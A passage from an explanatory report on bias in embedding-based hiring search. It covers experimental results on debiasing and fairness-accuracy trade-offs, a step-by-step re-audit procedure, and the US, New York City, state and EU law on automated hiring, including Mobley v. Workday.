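| Politics, Llama, 3 | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0.995 |
| Politics, Qwen, 3 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Politics, Gemma, 3 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| Gender, Llama, 3 | −0.76 | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gender, Qwen, 3 | −0.65 | −0.08 | 0.84 |
| Gender, Gemma, 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |

The political correction barely reduced Llama's performance because the database held equally many documents from each side. The gender correction reduced it more because the database had fewer documents about women than about men. Gemma's political answers stayed outside the limit because they were wrongly predicted to be within it already, so FARO kept the most similar documents. Gemma's gender scores are hard to interpret because it often refused to answer.

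The relevance figure is only a sum of cosine similarities. It doesn't measure the order of the documents or whether the answer is correct, so it could miss part of the loss in quality caused by reducing the bias.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Reordering candidates to reduce bias can't improve ranking quality if quality is measured by the same scores the system already sorts by. For the ten drivers, alternation lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.999 by that measure. But the drivers are equally good, and their scores differ only because of months out of work. Lower agreement with the system's scores is a real loss only if those scores are right.

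FairCVdb contains both biased and fair scores, so it can be used to check whether reducing bias makes a system less accurate. With text-embedding-3-small, scrubbing the biographies raised the average error against the biased scores from 0.062 to 0.082. A company that could compare only with its past decisions would conclude that scrubbing had increased its system's error by about a third. But the network found 73 of the 100 best candidates according to the fair scores, up from 67 before scrubbing. This number rose with all nine embedding models.

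This result depends on how the dataset was made. Its designers added the bias to the scores, so removing gender was bound to bring the predictions closer to the fair ones. Removing gender or background will make the results worse when the searcher needs that information, as with a leaflet on ovarian cancer. Some of the losses in accuracy in the experiments above were also clearly real. The fairest adversarial re-ranker put the right answers lower, and nothing suggests that the labels for those queries were wrong.

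Making a ranking fairer sometimes lowers its accuracy, but not always. Accuracy tends to fall only slightly, or even improve, when a remedy removes a distraction, such as names in a comparison of plots, or corrects biased labels. It tends to fall more when the database has too few good documents from one group, or when a company optimizes one fairness measure as far as possible. A finding of "no significant loss" doesn't rule out a moderate loss, which can easily go undetected in a test of 215 queries.

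### Passing one test and failing another

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys chose their model settings partly by KL-divergence, which measures how much the distribution of all men's predicted scores differs from that of all women's. On scrubbed biographies embedded with all-mpnet-base-v2, adversarial training improved the KL-divergence from 0.028 to 0.021 and slightly raised the impact ratio, from 0.72 to 0.75. But the network found different shares of the best men and the best women, and the gap between those shares grew from 0.129 to 0.232.

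| all-mpnet-base-v2, scrubbed biographies | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| KL-divergence | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Impact ratio in the top 100 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Best men found | 39 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| Best women found | 34 of 51 | 35 of 51 |

These measures can disagree because KL-divergence covers all 4,800 candidates in the test, while the other figures depend on the top 100. Two groups can have similar scores overall and still differ at the top. The network found six more of the best men and one more of the best women than before. An auditor who reported only the wider gap would hide the gain for both groups, and the KL-divergence alone would not show that nearly all of it went to men.

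### Testing again after a change

1. Before making the change, write down the fairness criterion, the cut-off *k* and the largest loss of quality the company will accept. Set aside job orders, profiles and names that nobody will use for tuning.
2. Run the old and new systems on the same cases, including every filter, rewriting step and re-ranker. For a chatbot, compare the final answers and the share of questions it refuses.
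3. Repeat the counterfactual test with fixed competitors and control edits. Include signals that the remedy didn't target. If the company removed names, for example, swap clubs, volunteer work and word endings.
4. Train a new classifier to predict group membership from the new vectors. Treat success as a reason to look for rank shifts.
5. Calculate selection rates and exposure for each group and for the combinations most at risk. Do this at every cut-off.
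6. Measure quality with ratings that don't come from past hiring decisions, both overall and for each group. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the systems. If NDCG falls by 0.005, with an interval from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.01, and the company accepts a loss of at most 0.01, the test hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss.
7. If the new system passes, give it to a random share of recruiters first, and record whom they contact as well as how many messages they send. Repeat steps 2 to 6 whenever the embedding model, the language model or the make-up of the database changes.

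## Meeting the law on automated hiring

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of violation, and a candidate ranking can involve either. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a recruiter filters out women. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group without a good enough business reason. An employer may be liable for disparate impact if its search engine ranks drivers lower for months out of work.

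A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The applicant first shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that does less harm. For an embedding-based search, the alternative could be another embedding model, since some models both find suitable candidates better and treat men and women more alike.

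A failed name-swap test shows that a name changed a candidate's rank, but disparate treatment normally requires intent. An employer that keeps using a model after seeing such a result is in a weaker legal position than one that never knew.

### The four-fifths guideline

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Yashwant and colleagues describe a procedure with substantially different selection rates as "presumptively suspect" under this rule, but the guidelines are more flexible. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

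Suppose a system selects 500 of 10,000 candidates from group A and 420 of 10,000 from group B. The ratio of selection rates is 0.84, which is above the threshold, but chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. For the ten drivers discussed earlier, the ratio in the top five is only 0.25, but a random order would produce a ratio that low or lower for group B about 10% of the time. An audit should therefore report the ratio together with a significance test.

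### Where federal enforcement stands

The federal government now largely opposes disparate-impact claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate-impact theory in April 2025.

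In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The office would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. Under that standard, an employer could probably defend a penalty for career gaps without showing that gaps predict how well applicants drive.

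Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines, so an employer should check whether they have been rescinded before citing them as current federal policy.

Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions don't bind courts. Wilson and Caliskan similarly noted that the underlying laws had not changed when the EEOC removed its 2022 guidance on hiring software in January 2025. The immediate risk for employers now comes mainly from private lawsuits and from states and cities.

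### Mobley v. Workday

The most important of these lawsuits is against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and received only rejections. One came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin, 2024), Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held that a software vendor can be liable for discrimination as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether a person or a program performs the function. Lin rejected Workday's argument that the discrimination laws don't cover software vendors. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

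Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A company that sells only a general-purpose embedding model seems closer to the spreadsheet maker, while one that sells a ranked shortlist seems closer to Workday. The ruling doesn't settle how to classify products between these two.

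Lin also held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because Mobley had alleged that it screened applicants but not that it found candidates for employers. A staffing company that searches its own database for drivers does find candidates, so it could also face liability as an employment agency.

In May 2025, Lin widened the case by provisionally allowing other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that she later included people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

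In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that it doesn't, so whether applicants have this protection depends partly on where they sue.

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability. Workday maintains that its technology evaluates only qualifications, but a system can respond to a proxy without having any field for the protected characteristic. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) explains that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and that the plaintiffs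 argue this could have indicated his race. An auditor could test whether the system responds to the college by swapping it for a comparable one.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's November 10 reply, which opposes the class and asks Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, now more than 15,000 people. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data did not include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has ruled on which claims can proceed, but no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated.

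Workday also points out that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Rejection rates could still differ between the two sets of employers, so this doesn't show the feature had no effect. A better test would compare each applicant group's selection rate with the feature on and off. Employers can run this test only if they record which candidates the software scored and which version it used.

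### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced an audit requirement since July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Wilson and Caliskan object that firms decide for themselves whether their use of a tool qualifies, and that human reviewers may defer to a biased ranking. The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so a recruiter's search through stored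 profiles of people who haven't applied appears to fall outside the law.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate:

$$\text{scoring rate}=\frac{\text{people in the group who score above the sample's median}}{\text{all people in the group}}$$

The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law requires the ratio to be published but does not set a minimum.

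The median is a poor cut-off for a search engine. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 0.48/0.52, or 0.92. But the ten highest scorers could all belong to group A, so a recruiter who opens only the top ten profiles would see no one from group B.

A second problem is that typical cosine similarities vary between queries. If applicants for a driving job score between 0.70 and 0.80 and an equal number of warehouse applicants score between 0.50 and 0.60, every driving applicant scores above the pooled median and every warehouse applicant below it. The ratio would then mostly reflect which group applied for which job. An auditor can avoid this by also calculating the ratio for each job order, with the cutoff set at the number of profiles recruiters usually open.

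Compliance appears to be weak. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the others may have had no covered tool or decided that theirs didn't qualify, and outsiders can't tell which. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) notes that penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation and that the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The auditors looked at 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found at least 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

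### State rules

California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. They don't require a bias audit, but courts can consider an employer's bias testing, including its quality, how recent it was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. Wilson and Caliskan add that in 2024 California became the first state to explicitly recognize discrimination against combinations of characteristics, so an audit there should also report results for combinations of race and gender. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many companies that replace human hiring decisions with software to notify candidates and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

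Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which requires employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. In March 2026, HR Dive reported that the law would take effect at the end of June, after being postponed from February. Because lawmakers have already moved the date once, employers should check both the date and their duties in the current statute. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

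### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk. A system that ranks candidates using embeddings fits that description, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if its system's output is used in the EU.

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, it may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which helps when candidates' groups are unknown. Employers that use the system must monitor it, assign trained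 people to oversee it and tell candidates about it. The Act sets no numerical limit comparable to the four-fifths guideline.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems. Before relying on the later date, a company can check the EU's Official Journal to confirm that it is in force. Early preparation helps under either date, because once a system is built, its provider can't easily reconstruct how it examined the training data.

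### What a compliant audit can miss

These rules mostly apply to the hiring tool as a whole, so an employer can comply without anyone testing the embedding model inside it. The EU Act comes closest to regulating components, because it requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. However, it exempts many components released under free and open-source licences, and many embedding models are available under such licences.

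Equal selection rates can also hide discrimination against individuals. Suppose 100 candidates from group A and 100 from group B compete for 40 places. Without names, the system would choose 16 from group A and 24 from group B. A penalty on names typical of group B changes this to 20 from each. The impact ratio is now 1, but four group B candidates have lost their places because of their names. A selection-rate audit would miss this discrimination, which a counterfactual test would detect.

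Pooling jobs has a similar effect. In this example, each job has 100 applicants from each group:

| Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 4 | 0.40 (B lower) |
| Warehouse worker | 30 | 36 | 0.83 (A lower) |
| Both together | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |

Sellers cites Stanford research that found the same weakness in practice: a tool can pass in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants.

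US case law gives employers a reason to check each stage of the hiring process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier stage. Title VII also requires applicants to identify the particular practice that harmed them, unless the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis. Saved results from the retriever and the re-ranker can show which stage caused a disparity, and can help either side in court.

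### Is re-ranking by group lawful?

An employer could respond to a poor impact ratio by reordering candidates to guarantee each group a share of the top places. In the US, that may itself be disparate treatment. When LinkedIn's algorithm reordered the ten drivers, one A driver dropped out of the top five. If the recruiter called only the top five, that driver could argue that he lost the call because of his group. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) that members of majority groups don't face a higher standard of proof.

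Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests" by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It is debatable whether a search ranking is such a test. Under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employer that takes race-conscious action to avoid disparate impact needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. An impact ratio of 0.7 alone may not be enough, since the employer might be able to justify the practice.

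The best legal argument for re-ranking rests on two Supreme Court decisions, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which allowed voluntary affirmative action plans to correct a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. The plans had to be limited and could not unnecessarily harm other workers. Defenders can add that a search result only brings candidates to a recruiter's attention and leaves the choice to her, though this argument is weaker if she never looks beyond the first page. However, Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that the agency has rescinded its guidance on voluntary plans because it considered it inconsistent with Title VII.

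A permanent quota applied automatically to every search is therefore a serious legal risk in the US, although these precedents don't deal with search rankings directly. Choosing a less biased embedding model or removing names from profiles is safer, because the system then ranks everyone by the same rule without using group membership. *Ricci* lets employers consider fairness to all groups while they design a selection process, which is a good reason to audit the system before launch.

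EU law leaves somewhat more room for positive action, but the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), it ruled against a scheme that automatically preferred equally qualified women where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar scheme that allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. A re-ranker that fills fixed shares without assessing candidates individually looks more like the scheme in *Kalanke*.
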